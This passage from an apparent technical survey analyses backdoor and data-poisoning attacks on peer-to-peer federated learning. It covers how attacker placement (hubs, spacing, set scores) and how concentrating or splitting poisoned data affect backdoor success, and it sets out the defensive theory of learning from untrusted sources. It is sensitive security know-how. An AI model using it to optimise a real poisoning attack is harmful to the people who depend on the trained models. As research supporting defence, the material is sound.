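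Pham and colleagues found an even larger effect of hubs in gossip learning. They corrupted up to 30% of 100 or 150 participants, choosing either the best-connected ones or random ones. In a graph whose degrees followed a Zipf law, which produces a few large hubs and many participants with a single neighbour, choosing by degree instead of at random raised backdoor success by 48 points on average. It also lowered clean accuracy by 38 points, which the attackers did not want. The differences were small in a small-world graph. The results section reports 1 point for backdoor success and 6 for clean accuracy, but the conclusion swaps the two figures.

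The Zipf graph is an extreme case. If its degrees follow Zipf's law closely, about 60% of participants have only one neighbour. Once the best-connected 30% are corrupted, hardly any honest participant has more than two neighbours. Most of those neighbours are corrupted, so honest participants have almost no contact with each other.

Pham and colleagues' algorithm also divides each model into parts and sends one part at a time. Randomly placed attackers did much more damage when the model was split into only one or four parts than when it was split more finely. With many parts, random attackers in the graphs without large hubs typically had a success rate between 10% and 20%, and in the small-world graph, choosing attackers by degree barely raised it. Pham and colleagues suggest that the parameters that respond to the trigger are then spread over so many parts that honest participants rarely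 receive them.

### One attacker at the centre or the edge

When a ranking is used to choose several attackers, it can fail because the top candidates are too close together. Saha, Nova and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Fenics*, a software framework for testing attacks, by corrupting only one of ten participants at a time. The participants classify pictures of clothing for 15 rounds, and the attacker adds random noise to its model in five of them.

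Without an attack, accuracy settled at about 91% by round 7. With the attacker in the centre, it dropped from 86.84% to 10.23% in a single round, and training never settled. With the attacker at the edge, where it had just one neighbour, training settled at round 10 and accuracy stayed above 80%. Saha and colleagues report overall accuracies of 84.4% with the central attacker and 88.5% with the one at the edge, a much smaller difference than the single-round drop suggests.

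The drop is hard to explain. With ten classes, an average accuracy of 10% means that practically every model was performing at chance, and the central attacker would need nearly everyone as a neighbour to cause this within one round. The two attackers also attacked in different rounds, and participants had different amounts of data, with the averaging rule giving more weight to those with more. The experiment is consistent with a central attacker doing more harm, but it can't show how much more.

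### Uneven data and broken connections

The graph also doesn't show who has which data. Syros and colleagues distributed the digits more and more unevenly while keeping the attackers among the participants with the highest PageRank. Learning slowed and the attack became more successful. They explain that fewer honest participants then have enough correctly labelled images of each digit to counter the magnified updates. With uneven data, the results of the attacker with a partial view also varied so much that the distribution of data affected success more than the missing knowledge did.

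Missed updates also helped the attackers, but only early in training. When Syros and colleagues let each participant miss updates from up to six neighbours, attack success generally rose at 80% and 90% clean accuracy but not at 95% or 97%. Losing six of 13 models raises each remaining model's weight in the average from 1/13 to 1/7, but if failures are random, they remove corrupted updates as often as honest ones, so a corrupted neighbour's average weight hardly changes. Attack success may have risen because honest learning slowed, giving the attack more rounds before accuracy reached a given level. An attacker who could selectively cut off honest neighbours would gain weight directly.

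Failures can also make a ranking out of date. When Piaseczny and colleagues removed participants and edges after the attackers had chosen their positions, random attackers did the most harm on sparse scale-free graphs in all but the mildest of four settings. Such graphs easily break into pieces, and a hub may lose the connections that made it valuable. In the gossip experiments of Pham and colleagues, participants dropped out only temporarily, and each was online 20% of the time. Hubs kept their advantage under these conditions, and 40 random attackers in the Zipf graph did only about 5% more harm than 20 chosen by degree. Five attackers had little effect whether they were chosen at random or by degree.

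## Several corrupted participants: clustered or far apart

A centrality ranking scores each participant as if it were the only corrupted one. But corrupted participants also send their models to each other, so some of their weight ends up with other corrupted participants instead of in honest models. The five most central participants may therefore not be the five that would do the most harm together.

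In the simplest example, a six-node ring, all participants have the same score on every centrality measure. Each gives a weight of 1/3 to its own model and to each neighbour's. After one round of averaging, an update has weight 1/3 in the sender's model and in each neighbour's. After two rounds, it has weight 3/9 in the sender's model, 2/9 in each neighbour's and 1/9 in each model two edges away.

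Now suppose that two participants are corrupted and that each sends a bad update in both of two rounds. When training stops, the earlier updates have been through two rounds of averaging and the later ones through one. The four honest participants then hold this much weight from them:

| Corrupted pair | From the later updates | From the earlier updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 6/9 | 8/9 | 14/9 |
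| Two edges apart | 12/9 | 10/9 | 22/9 |
| Opposite each other | 12/9 | 12/9 | 24/9 |

The neighbours do the least harm because each puts a third of its latest update into the other's model.

The relative difference shrinks as training gets longer. Old updates spread evenly around the ring wherever they started, so the opposite pair's total is never more than 2 higher. After 30 rounds, the totals are 40 and 38. On a ring of 50 participants, where updates take longer to spread all the way around, they are about 51 and 43 after the same number of rounds.

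Centrality scores can also point to the wrong pair when they do differ. In the nine-node graph of two groups and a link, the top two participants by betweenness or closeness are the link and one of its neighbours. With Metropolis weights, the honest participants' total exposure to that pair over five rounds is 5.7. Their exposure to the link's two neighbours, one in each group, is 7.7, the highest for any pair. These two neighbours also have the highest degree, so an attacker using degree would choose correctly here.

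Network scientists face the same problem when they choose a group of nodes with high closeness, meaning that the average distance from the other nodes to the group is small.

*Scaling up Group Closeness Maximization* (2017) compares the best group in real networks with the same number of individually top-ranked nodes. In most of these networks, the two sets shared only 30% to 60% of their members.

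### A score for the whole set

To compare whole sets of corrupted participants, Gabrielli and Tolomei extend cumulative exposure from one source to many. For a set $C$ of $m$ corrupted participants and the set $H$ of honest ones, their score is

$$\Phi_T(C) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i \in H}\sum_{k \in C}(W^t)_{ik}$$

They call it Byzantine Placement Influence. In the linear model behind it, every corrupted participant adds the same push $\alpha u$ to its model each round, everyone averages according to $W$, and honest training does not strengthen or weaken the effect of these pushes. After $T$ rounds, the honest models have moved by $\alpha\,\Phi_T(C)$ on average.

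With a doubly stochastic $W$, the score simplifies as it did for a single source. Because columns sum to one, the updates that $m$ participants send in one round always have a total weight of $m$ across the network. Over $T$ rounds, that makes $mT$. Subtract the part that the corrupted participants hold themselves, and the honest participants have the rest:

$$\Phi_T(C) = \frac{mT - R_T(C)}{n-m}, \qquad R_T(C) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i,k \in C}(W^t)_{ik}$$

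For a given number of corrupted participants, $mT$ and $n-m$ are fixed, so only $R_T(C)$ depends on where those participants are in the network. $R_T(C)$ is the weight that corrupted participants keep, get back or pass to one another.

The total weight that honest participants give to corrupted ones can depend greatly on where the corrupted ones are. Suppose that in the ring of cliques, each group of five has two members with one outside edge each. Five corrupted participants get a total weight of 1/3 in the first round if they fill one group. They get 3.67, eleven times as much, if each is in a different group and has no outside edges.

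The score captures overlap only in a limited sense. Gabrielli and Tolomei write that it captures overlap because two well-connected participants next to the same region may expose fewer honest participants than two less connected ones far apart. But if an honest participant has two corrupted neighbours, its exposures to them add up. The shared neighbour lowers the score only because it passes some of each corrupted model on to the other corrupted participant.

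In the first round on the six-node ring, honest participants give a total weight of 4/3 to a corrupted pair two edges apart and the same total to an opposite pair. When the pair is two edges apart, the honest participant between them gives them 2/3, the two on the outside give 1/3 each, and the fourth gives nothing. When the pair is opposite, all four give 1/3 each. The two pairs get the same score because it measures average exposure rather than coverage, which is the number of honest participants the attack reaches.

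Which pair does more harm depends on how harm grows with exposure. If a backdoor works on any participant that gives corrupted models a weight of at least 1/4, the opposite pair backdoors all four honest participants and the other pair backdoors three. If the weight must be at least 1/2, the opposite pair backdoors none and the other pair backdoors one. Pan and Tang's image experiment suggests that such thresholds exist.

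*A Unified Framework for Extending Centrality Measures to Groups* (2026) treats this as a general choice about how to combine the contributions of a group's members. In its example of placing three stores, adding the contributions makes the three most central buildings the best group. Gabrielli and Tolomei's score also adds contributions, but it can favour corrupted participants that are far apart because it counts only the exposure of honest participants.

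Finding the highest-scoring set is hard because there are about 2.1 million ways to choose five participants out of 50. Gabrielli and Tolomei therefore build up the set one participant at a time, always adding whoever raises the score most, which takes 240 evaluations. With a symmetric $W$, such as Metropolis weights give, adding participant $r$ changes the honest participants' total exposure by

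$$T - M_{rr} - 2\sum_{k \in C} M_{rk}, \qquad M = \sum_{t=1}^{T} W^t$$

The term $M_{rr}$ is the weight that stays with $r$ or returns to it, which is small for a participant that passes its updates on quickly. The last term penalizes closeness to participants already in the set. It has a factor of two because the new participant's updates reach the others, and theirs reach a participant that no longer counts as honest. A good addition is therefore well placed and far from the rest, and the formula determines how much placement and distance each count.

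A participant chosen early can turn out to be a poor choice once the others are chosen. A second version of the search therefore tries swapping each member of the set for each participant outside it, makes the swap that raises the score most, and repeats until no swap raises it. This search can still miss the best set, because an improvement might require two swaps at once.

### Choosing by distance alone

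Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks*, had earlier proposed a method that tries to maximise the average distance between attackers and ignores centrality. Since exact maximisation is hard, the method gives each participant a region consisting of its nearest participants. The size of a region is the number of participants divided by the number of attackers. The method places the first attacker at random and each further attacker where its region overlaps least with the regions of those already placed.

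On the six-node ring with two attackers, each region has three members. Only the participant opposite the first attacker has a region that doesn't overlap with the first attacker's, so the method finds the best pair. But it ignores how well connected a participant is, and in a scale-free graph it may well pick one with few neighbours.

The hybrid that Piaseczny and colleagues added in 2025 is meant to correct this. Each attacker starts at one of the spaced-out positions and, with some probability, hops to the neighbour with the highest eigenvector centrality, after which it may hop again. They designed the hybrid to make fewer hops in graphs with high clustering and large differences in degree. The second condition is surprising, because large differences in degree make a central position valuable.

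The main measure in their experiments is accumulated accuracy loss, which adds up the gap between clean and attacked accuracy over all rounds from the start of the attack. It rewards attacks that work quickly as well as those that end with low accuracy. With 25 participants, a fifth of them corrupted, and IID data, the comparison came out as follows:

| Graph | Sparse | Medium density | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
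| Geometric | Spacing and hybrid up to 17.2% ahead of random | Random about 1.8% ahead of both | Spacing and hybrid up to 21.8% ahead of random |
| Erdős–Rényi | Spacing about 9% ahead of the next best | Little difference | Little difference |
| Scale-free | Eigenvector centrality best, with spacing and hybrid about 4.3% behind | Random best | Hybrid 16.7% and spacing 14.5% ahead of random |

On sparse geometric graphs, honest participants' final accuracy was 19.9% with the hybrid and 20.6% with plain spacing, compared with 21.4% for random attackers and 34.3% for eigenvector centrality. Most of the advantage over centrality therefore came from avoiding clusters, which random placement usually does too. Careful spacing mainly made the attack faster. With it, accuracy reached its lowest point around round 60, and random attackers had not brought it that low by round 100.

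The advantage was smaller when participants had images from only three of the ten classes. Piaseczny and colleagues say they can only theorise about the cause. They suggest that the classes held by the attackers and their neighbours then also matter, and that models had learned less by the time the attack began.

If central attackers are weak because they bunch together, centrality should work better when there are few attackers, and the results fit this. In the 2023 experiments, with a single attacker among ten participants on a geometric graph, eigenvector centrality was about 20% ahead of the spacing method, which always picks its first attacker at random. With five attackers among 100 participants, spacing led the next-best method by 66.5%. Piaseczny and colleagues also found that on scale-free graphs, centrality worked well in networks of 10 and 25 participants but lost its advantage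 in larger networks with more attackers.

Piaseczny and colleagues also report an improvement of up to 678.6%, which comes from a single setting, a geometric graph with 25 participants and two attackers. This figure is the hybrid's lead over the next-best attack, divided by the next-best attack's accumulated loss, so the hybrid did nearly eight times as much damage by this measure. But this ratio can be large simply because the other attack did very little. If the next-best attack had caused a loss of a quarter of a percentage point per round, for example, the hybrid would have caused a loss of about two points. In the network of 50 participants with five attackers, the lead over random choice was about 45%.

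### Degree, spacing and the set score compared

Gabrielli and Tolomei tested all these approaches except the hybrid on the six graphs from the previous section, again with five of 50 participants corrupted. In the attack on accuracy, all corrupted participants push their models in the same random direction, as the linear model behind the score assumes. In the backdoor attack, they only alter their training data, so the attack departs from that model. The table gives averages over five runs. Its results for the set score come from the search that includes exchanges.

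| Graph | Backdoor success: degree | Spacing | Set score | Accuracy drop (points): degree | Spacing | Set score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 49.6% | 34.3% | 59.5% | 19.6 | 17.1 | 20.5 |
| Core-periphery | 50.4% | 31.9% | 60.6% | 19.3 | 17.1 | 20.8 |
| Uneven communities | 56.0% | 29.7% | 64.7% | 20.6 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
| Ring of cliques | 37.0% | 42.7% | 44.0% | 18.4 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
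| Dragonfly | 39.1% | 46.0% | 45.3% | 19.9 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| Geometric | 29.3% | 35.6% | 48.9% | 15.3 | 18.4 | 20.6 |

Corrupting the participants with the highest degree works well in the first three graphs, but corrupting participants who are far apart works better in the other three. In the ring of cliques and the dragonfly graph, where participants have similar degrees, an attacker gains more by corrupting participants in different groups.

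In the geometric graph, spacing attackers apart raised backdoor success only slightly, from 32.3% with random placement to 35.6%. Choosing them by degree alone did slightly worse than random placement, while choosing them by the set score raised success to 48.9%. Attackers in this graph evidently need to be both well connected and far apart, and neither simple method ensures both.

The set score is also the only method that never does badly. Its backdoor success rate averages 54% over the six graphs, compared with 44% for degree, 37% for spacing and 29% for random placement. Another method beats it only on the dragonfly graph, where spacing leads by 0.7 points, well within the margin of error.

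Five runs per graph are too few to settle some of these comparisons. In all three graphs with hubs or a core, the 95% confidence intervals for the set score and degree overlap, so the set score's lead over degree is uncertain there. The two intervals don't overlap in the geometric graph, and the set score's lead over spacing is equally clear in the graphs with hubs or a core. Since all the methods used the same five random seeds, comparing them run by run would measure their differences more precisely.

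Gabrielli and Tolomei tested the score more directly by checking whether sets with higher values do more damage. They compared four sets on the ring of cliques, and the distances between the honest models and their clean versions followed the predicted order, but four sets on one graph are not much evidence. They also drew 5,000 random sets for each of the six graphs and found that the sets chosen by their search scored at or near the top of the range. This confirms that the search works but doesn't show whether the score predicts harm.

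The simple version of the search did nearly as well as the one with exchanges. Accuracy dropped by an average of 20.8 points with the simple version and 20.9 with exchanges, and the simple version had higher backdoor success on two of the six graphs. A slightly higher score doesn't guarantee a more harmful attack, because the score doesn't account for training.

The experiments also simplify the setting by giving participants IID images of handwritten digits, letting the attacker know the whole graph, and having corrupted participants leave each other's models out of their averages. This last choice keeps neighbouring corrupted participants from reinforcing each other's backdoors, so the tests may understate what a cluster could do. The score assumes plain averaging, though Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested it against participants that filter what they receive.

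Spacing attackers apart looks much worse on scale-free graphs in Gabrielli and Tolomei's experiments than in Piaseczny and colleagues', where it came close to the best method. Piaseczny and colleagues' attackers never averaged in anyone else's model and made up a fifth of the network, so they could eventually shift everyone's models from almost any position. Gabrielli and Tolomei's attackers made up a tenth and kept averaging in honest models. A poorly connected attacker of this kind has much less effect in 30 rounds.

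### A proof that does not settle the question

Piaseczny and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that eigenvector centrality is not the best way to choose attackers. Let $X$ be the models under attack, $\hat X$ the models in the same training run without it, and $\delta_j$ the total change that the attack makes to participant $j$'s gradients over the run. With $v_j$ for eigenvector centrality and $\eta$ for the step size, their lemma has the form

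$$\mathbb{E}\|X - \hat X\|^2 \;\ge\; \eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{j \in C} v_j \delta_j\Big\|^2 - \eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{j \in H} v_j \delta_j\Big\|^2$$

The lemma replaces the corrupted participants' actual gradients with a minimum attack strength. Corrupting more central participants increases the bound's first term. But the second term also depends on how far the attack disturbs honest participants, so Piaseczny and colleagues conclude that choosing whom to corrupt by centrality will not generally maximise the bound.

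The proof assumes that all participants have the same number of neighbours. In a connected graph, this gives them all the same eigenvector centrality, so the lemma can't show that choosing more central participants is a mistake.

Its last step is also wrong because it relies on the inequality $|a+b|^2 \ge |a|^2 - |b|^2$, where $a$ is the contribution of the corrupted participants and $b$ that of the honest ones. This fails for $a = 2$ and $b = -1$, where the left side is 1 and the right side is 3. Halving the first term on the right makes the inequality true, so this part of the proof is easy to repair, but the resulting bound is weaker.

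Even a correct bound would not support the conclusion, because it would only guarantee a minimum amount of damage from an attack. A set of participants that doesn't maximise this minimum could still do the most damage in practice. The experiments are better evidence against choosing participants by centrality, as is the ring, where equally central pairs do very different amounts of harm.

### What the best leaders have in common

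Research on leaders in networks gives a more rigorous account of the balance between centrality and distance. *Joint Centrality Distinguishes Optimal Leaders in Noisy Networks* (Fitch and Leonard, 2014) considers a group that has to track an outside signal. A few leaders know the signal and match it exactly. The followers compare themselves only with their neighbours, and random noise keeps disturbing them. The best leaders are those that keep the followers closest to the signal.

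A leader of this kind behaves much like a corrupted participant that ignores what it receives and always sends the same model. The main difference is that followers drift because of noise, whereas honest participants' data pull them steadily in another direction.

The solution uses an analogy with electricity. Imagine every edge as a resistor of one ohm, and let $r(i,S)$ be the resistance between follower $i$ and all the leaders in set $S$ wired together. It is low when there are many short routes to the leaders. Patterson, Yi and Zhang (2017), in *A Resistance Distance-Based Approach for Optimal Leader Selection in Noisy Consensus Networks*, prove that with noise of unit strength, the followers' total variance around the signal is half the sum of these resistances. Fitch and Leonard define joint centrality by a longer matrix formula, but comparing the two results shows that it comes to

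$$\rho_S = \frac{n}{\sum_{i \notin S} r(i,S)}$$

For a single leader, joint centrality is the same as information centrality, which resembles closeness but counts every route, not only the shortest. For several leaders, it is higher when they are central and when they are far apart. On the six-node ring, two opposite nodes have a joint centrality of 2.25, and two neighbours have 1.5.

Fitch and Leonard give an example with 16 nodes in which the best single leader is not part of the best pair, and neither member of the best pair is among the best three. Adding leaders one at a time therefore can't find the best set in that graph. It also fails on a ring, where the best positions are evenly spaced. Once two leaders are opposite each other, the third can only go into one of the halves, which on a large ring makes the total variance about 12.5% higher than with three evenly spaced leaders.

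Choosing participants one at a time can still be good enough. Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, ask where in a social network to place people who never change their minds so that they shift the average opinion most. They prove that each additional stubborn person shifts it further, but by less the more there already are. By a standard theorem, choosing one at a time achieves at least 63% of the best possible result for any quantity that has these two properties and starts at zero.

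The best distance between leaders depends on the graph. On a long line, a single leader is best placed in the middle, and two leaders are best placed a fifth of the way in from each end. Those two positions are slightly further apart than the quarter points, which would minimise the average distance to the nearest leader. Participants between the two leaders are influenced by both, so they can be further from the nearest leader than those at the ends.

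In trees, the best pair can be close together. Patterson and colleagues found the best two leaders in trees with at least four levels below the root, where every node above the bottom level has the same number of children. With two children per node, the best leaders are four edges apart, each two levels below the root and on opposite sides of it. With three children, they are two edges apart. With four or more, they are the root and one of its children, one edge apart. A leader further down one branch would mainly help that branch, which holds a smaller share of the network when there are more branches.

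Fitch and Leonard also consider leaders that follow the signal only weakly and are themselves noisy. As the leaders follow the signal very weakly, the best pair becomes the two nodes with the highest information centrality, however close together they are. Spacing matters more as the leaders follow the signal more strongly. If corrupted participants behave similarly, an attacker who pushes hard would gain more from spreading them out than one who pushes gently to avoid notice.

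## A fixed amount of bad data: one participant or many

Suppose a network contains a fixed number of mislabelled images. One participant may have them all because its annotator was careless, or every participant may have a few because they all used the same faulty labelling tool. An attacker with a limited supply of bad data can choose between these arrangements. Comparing attacks with three and five corrupted participants doesn't show whether concentrating or spreading the bad data is worse, because the larger group usually also has more bad data in total.

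### When effects simply add up

In the earlier one-number example, clean data pull the model towards 0 and bad data pull it towards 1. Let all participants have equally large datasets, and let $c_k$ be the share of participant $k$'s data that is bad. The value that best fits this participant's data is then $c_k$, and with small training steps the network settles near

$$\sum_k \pi_k\, c_k$$

where $\pi_k$ is the participant's long-run weight. For a fixed total $C = \sum_k c_k$, an even split over $n$ participants gives $C/n$. Putting everything on participant $k$ gives $C\pi_k$, which is $n\pi_k$ times as much. The worst arrangement therefore puts all the bad data on the participant with the largest long-run weight.

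Here the five-node star contains just enough bad data to fill one participant's dataset. Under uniform neighbour averaging, the model settles near 0.38 if the hub has all of it, 0.15 if one leaf does, and 0.20 if it is spread evenly, making a fifth of each participant's data bad. Putting it all at the hub therefore has 25/13 times the effect of spreading it evenly, and putting it all at one leaf has 10/13 times the effect. Under Metropolis weights, the result is 0.20 in all three cases.

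The long-run weights add up to one, so the ratio $n\pi_k$ averages one over all participants. If the bad data land on a random participant, concentrating them there instead of spreading them over many doesn't change the expected harm, but it makes the harm less predictable. An attacker gains from concentrating the data only if they can choose which participant holds them.

When training is short, how the bad data is divided matters even under Metropolis weights, because a leaf's updates take time to spread, while an even split affects everyone equally from the start. An even split also leaves no participant strictly honest, so a fair comparison has to measure harm over the same set of participants in both cases.

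### Limits, saturation and thresholds

A participant can hold at most one dataset's worth of bad data. An attacker with more than that must corrupt a second participant, and if the effects are additive, the best choice is the one with the next-highest long-run weight. In Gabrielli and Tolomei's core-periphery graph under uniform averaging, five datasets' worth of bad data would have about 23% of the total weight if held by five typical core members, 10% if shared equally by all 50 participants, and about 7% if held by five typical peripheral members.

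Corrupted participants can get around this limit by magnifying their updates. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), an early study of training with a server, reports that in a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight corrupted participants who manipulated their models were enough to reach a backdoor success rate of 50%, whereas data poisoning alone needed 400. Honest participants can respond by clipping, which shrinks any update above a set size. This limits what one source can contribute, so it favours spreading the corruption across more participants.

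Local training may also saturate, which would favour spreading the bad data too. The first hundred bad examples may teach a model most of what it will learn from them, so that another hundred add little. A threshold would instead favour concentrating the data. If a model learns the backdoor only after training on a certain number of triggered images, dividing those images among many participants may leave every model clean.

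To compare these effects, we replace $c_k$ in the sum with a function $f(c_k)$. The functions below are only illustrations, and we apply them to the star under uniform averaging with one dataset's worth of bad data.

| Effect of a bad share $c$ at its source | Hub alone | One leaf alone | Even split | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: $c$ | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.38, all on the hub |
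| Capped: never more than 1/2 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.27, half on the hub and half on the leaves |
| Saturating: $\sqrt{c}$ | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.49, 61% on the hub and 10% on each leaf |
| Threshold: $c$, but nothing below 1/2 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.38, all on the hub |

With a cap or saturation, splitting the bad data evenly does more harm than giving it all to the hub, but the most harmful split still gives the hub more than any leaf. Under Metropolis weights, a participant's position has no effect, and only the shape of the function matters. An even split then has twice the effect of a single source with the cap, 2.2 times the effect with saturation, and no effect with the threshold.

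The honest participants' models can also have a threshold, as Pan and Tang's image experiment suggests. Spreading a small amount of bad data might then leave every model just below the threshold, while concentrating it might push a few over.

Bad data is generally harder to detect when it is spread across many participants, because a participant that sends extreme updates stands out. Syros and colleagues note that poisoning more of a participant's data, or magnifying its updates more, makes the backdoor more successful but lowers accuracy on clean data, which can reveal the attack. But each additional corrupted participant is another that could be caught, and a group may attract attention by sending similar updates.

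### What happens when attackers push harder

Piaseczny and colleagues provide some evidence of saturation. They varied the attack power, which is the amount by which attackers change each pixel of their training images, and tested values of 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 on geometric, Erdős–Rényi and scale-free graphs with 25 participants. Accumulated accuracy loss grew with attack power, but more and more slowly.

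They suggest two causes. Honest participants average the poisoned models with their own, and an attacker who changes only the data can shift a model only so far. Averaging alone can't explain the pattern, because doubling the shift in a poisoned model also doubles its effect on the average. The second cause is more plausible. The two highest powers exceed the full range of ordinary pixel values, so little of the original image can be left.

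Part of the slowdown may come from using accuracy to measure harm. With ten classes, accuracy can hardly fall below the 10% expected from guessing, and in the main experiments on these kinds of graph, most attacks had already reduced it to around 20%. The models could therefore keep getting worse without losing much more accuracy.

All attackers in a run had the same power and their number stayed fixed, so total power rose with each attacker's power. If the harm from separate attackers added up in full, the flattening curve would mean that many weak attackers do more harm than a few strong ones with the same total power. But Piaseczny and colleagues also found that raising the share of attackers from 10% to 20% did little extra harm in larger networks, so adding attackers has diminishing returns too.

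The placement methods ranked in the same order at every attack power, so the experiment provides no evidence that spacing attackers apart becomes more valuable as their power increases. However, even the weakest attackers tested ignored their neighbours' models entirely.

### Four attackers against one

The best-known evidence for spreading bad data across participants comes from training with a server. In *DBA* (distributed backdoor attack), Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) cut a trigger into pieces and gave one piece to each attacker. For images, they compared four attackers, each training on a quarter of the trigger, with one attacker training on the whole trigger. The total number of altered pixels was about the same in both cases.

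Four attackers did better than one on three image datasets, and three did better than one on a loan dataset. In one version of the attack, each attacker sent a single, greatly magnified update. Fifty rounds later, the backdoor on handwritten digits still worked 89% of the time with four attackers and 21% of the time with one.

The group of four also did better than the single attacker against two defences. The geometric median gives less weight to updates far from the rest, and on digits each of the four was only about half as far from the median as the single attacker. FoolsGold reduces the weight of participants that keep sending similar updates. It often gave each member of the group less weight than the single attacker, but the group's combined weight was higher.

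These comparisons match the number of pixels but not the number of updates, because four attackers get four chances to change the model. In an appendix, Xie and colleagues let the single attacker send as many updates as the group, each with proportionally less bad data. When they lowered the share of bad examples in each batch, the group did better on the loan and digit datasets, and the single attacker did better on the two harder image datasets. When they instead used a fraction of the attacker's dataset for each update, the group's backdoor lasted longer.

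In *SoK*, a review with its own experiments, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) separated the effect of adding attackers from the effect of dividing the trigger among them by also testing several attackers who all use the whole trigger. Going from one attacker to four or fourteen raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average, depending on the setting. Dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had been tuned equally well. Dividing it also didn't make their updates harder for a server to filter out.

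Their repeat of the magnified attack comes closest to holding the total fixed. Four attackers with the whole trigger sent one update each, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 further rounds of honest training, their success rate was 22.8 points higher than that of one attacker who sent a single update. One attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of the group. Four bad updates therefore did roughly the same harm whether they came from one participant or four, which matches the linear calculation for a server that gives everyone equal weight. However, no update in this test was four times as large as the others, so caps and saturation had little opportunity to affect the result.

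These studies also provide evidence of thresholds. When Xie and colleagues gave each attacker only one pixel of the trigger, the backdoor for digits rarely worked. In Lian and colleagues' experiments with small image models, divided triggers often failed when attackers made two passes over their data per round. With four or six passes, they worked in at least four of five runs. The threshold therefore depends on both how long attackers train and how much bad data they have.

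On a graph, the pieces of a trigger may also fail to reach the same participants. *DBA-DFL* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten attackers on a ring of 40 participants, again with equal numbers of altered pixels. When the attackers divided the trigger among all ten, the backdoor worked 66% of the time with one training algorithm and 71% with another. It worked 78% and 76% of the time when they used the whole trigger, and 80% and 83% when they divided it within groups of nearby attackers. Liu and colleagues argue that a small piece is too weak to spread across the whole network.

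All three versions had ten attackers, so they test how to divide a trigger but not how many participants should share the bad data. None of the experiments described so far fixes the total amount of bad data on a graph and varies the number of participants who hold it. Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen attack studies and found none that varied the number of attackers and the division of the trigger independently. The factor of 25/13 for the star's hub therefore remains a prediction. Testing it would require training the same network with the same bad images placed on the hub, then on one leaf, then divided among all participants, and repeating this for several totals under both averaging rules.

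### Why a few bad sources are easier to deal with

The defender's side has stronger theory. For example, a server might collect 100 coin tosses from each of 100 participants to test whether a coin is fair. If one participant reports 100 heads, the overall share of heads rises by about half a percentage point, but the server can easily spot that participant because honest reports rarely fall outside 40 to 60 heads. If every participant instead has one toss replaced by a head, the share rises by the same amount, but no report stands out because each contains only half an extra head on average.

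Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, make this precise for any distribution over a finite set of outcomes, such as the words people type after a given phrase. Each source provides at least $k$ samples. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sources can send anything, and the others draw from distributions that differ from the true one by at most $\eta$. The server can then learn the true distribution with an error of order

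$$\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k}}$$

and no method can do better by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited sources. A slight distortion of everyone's data enters through $\eta$ at full size, whereas corruption confined to a few sources shrinks as each source provides more samples. A bad source has to look like an honest one to avoid standing out, and honest batches vary less as they get larger. With only one sample per source, this protection disappears. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, note that an error of order $\varepsilon$ is then unavoidable.

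The guarantee is of little direct use to a small network. Qiao and Valiant prove it for $\varepsilon$ below 1/900 and on the order of $(n+k)/\varepsilon^2$ sources, where $n$ is the number of possible outcomes. With one bad source in a thousand and 100 samples from each, that means at least around a hundred million sources. Their methods can also take exponential time to run, but Chen and colleagues found faster algorithms that avoid this.

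Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, prove a similar result for training models, with any number of sources. They compare two datasets by looking for the model whose average error differs most between them:

$$d(S_i, S_j) = \sup_h \left|\hat R_i(h) - \hat R_j(h)\right|$$

Here $\hat R_i(h)$ is the average error of model $h$ on dataset $S_i$. The server trusts a source if its dataset is close to at least half of the others, and trains on all trusted data. If most sources are honest, every trusted source is close to at least one honest source, so corrupted data that passes this test can do little harm.

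With $N$ sources of $m$ samples each, of which a share $\alpha$ is corrupted, the error above that of the best possible model is typically of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)Nm}} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{m}}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual error from learning on all the clean data, and the second is the price of corruption. Both go to zero as each source provides more data. Adding sources isn't enough, because Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force an error of order $\alpha/m$ however many sources there are.

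The server must also keep each source's data separate. If it merges all the data before training, an adversary who controls the same sources can force an error of order $\alpha$ no matter how much data there is, because the merged dataset no longer shows which samples came from the same source.

This approach requires honest participants to have IID data, since unusual but honest data could otherwise look corrupted. Konstantinov and colleagues also don't consider how much computation it needs, and searching over every possible neural network isn't practical.

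### What a participant can't see

A participant in peer-to-peer learning can compare its model only with its neighbours' models. Even if few participants are corrupted overall, they may make up half of its neighbourhood. A leaf of the star can compare its model only with the hub's, so if the two differ, there is no majority to show which one is wrong.

The models it receives are also mixtures. If one leaf of the star is corrupted, the other three leaves never receive that leaf's model. They receive the hub's model, which contains a fifth of each participant's, and they cannot separate the parts. Their position is much like that of a server that has merged all the data, although Konstantinov and colleagues' proof covers merged datasets, not averaged models.

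Only the hub receives the corrupted leaf's model directly, so only the hub can compare it with the others. Averaging gradually turns corruption from one source into a small distortion of everyone's model, which is the hardest kind to remove. The sender's immediate neighbours are best placed to catch a bad update, before they average it into their own models.

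## When honest participants filter what they receive

Under plain averaging, a corrupted neighbour can move an honest participant's model arbitrarily far by sending a large enough change. Robust aggregation limits this by discarding, shrinking or down-weighting suspicious models.

### Three kinds of filter

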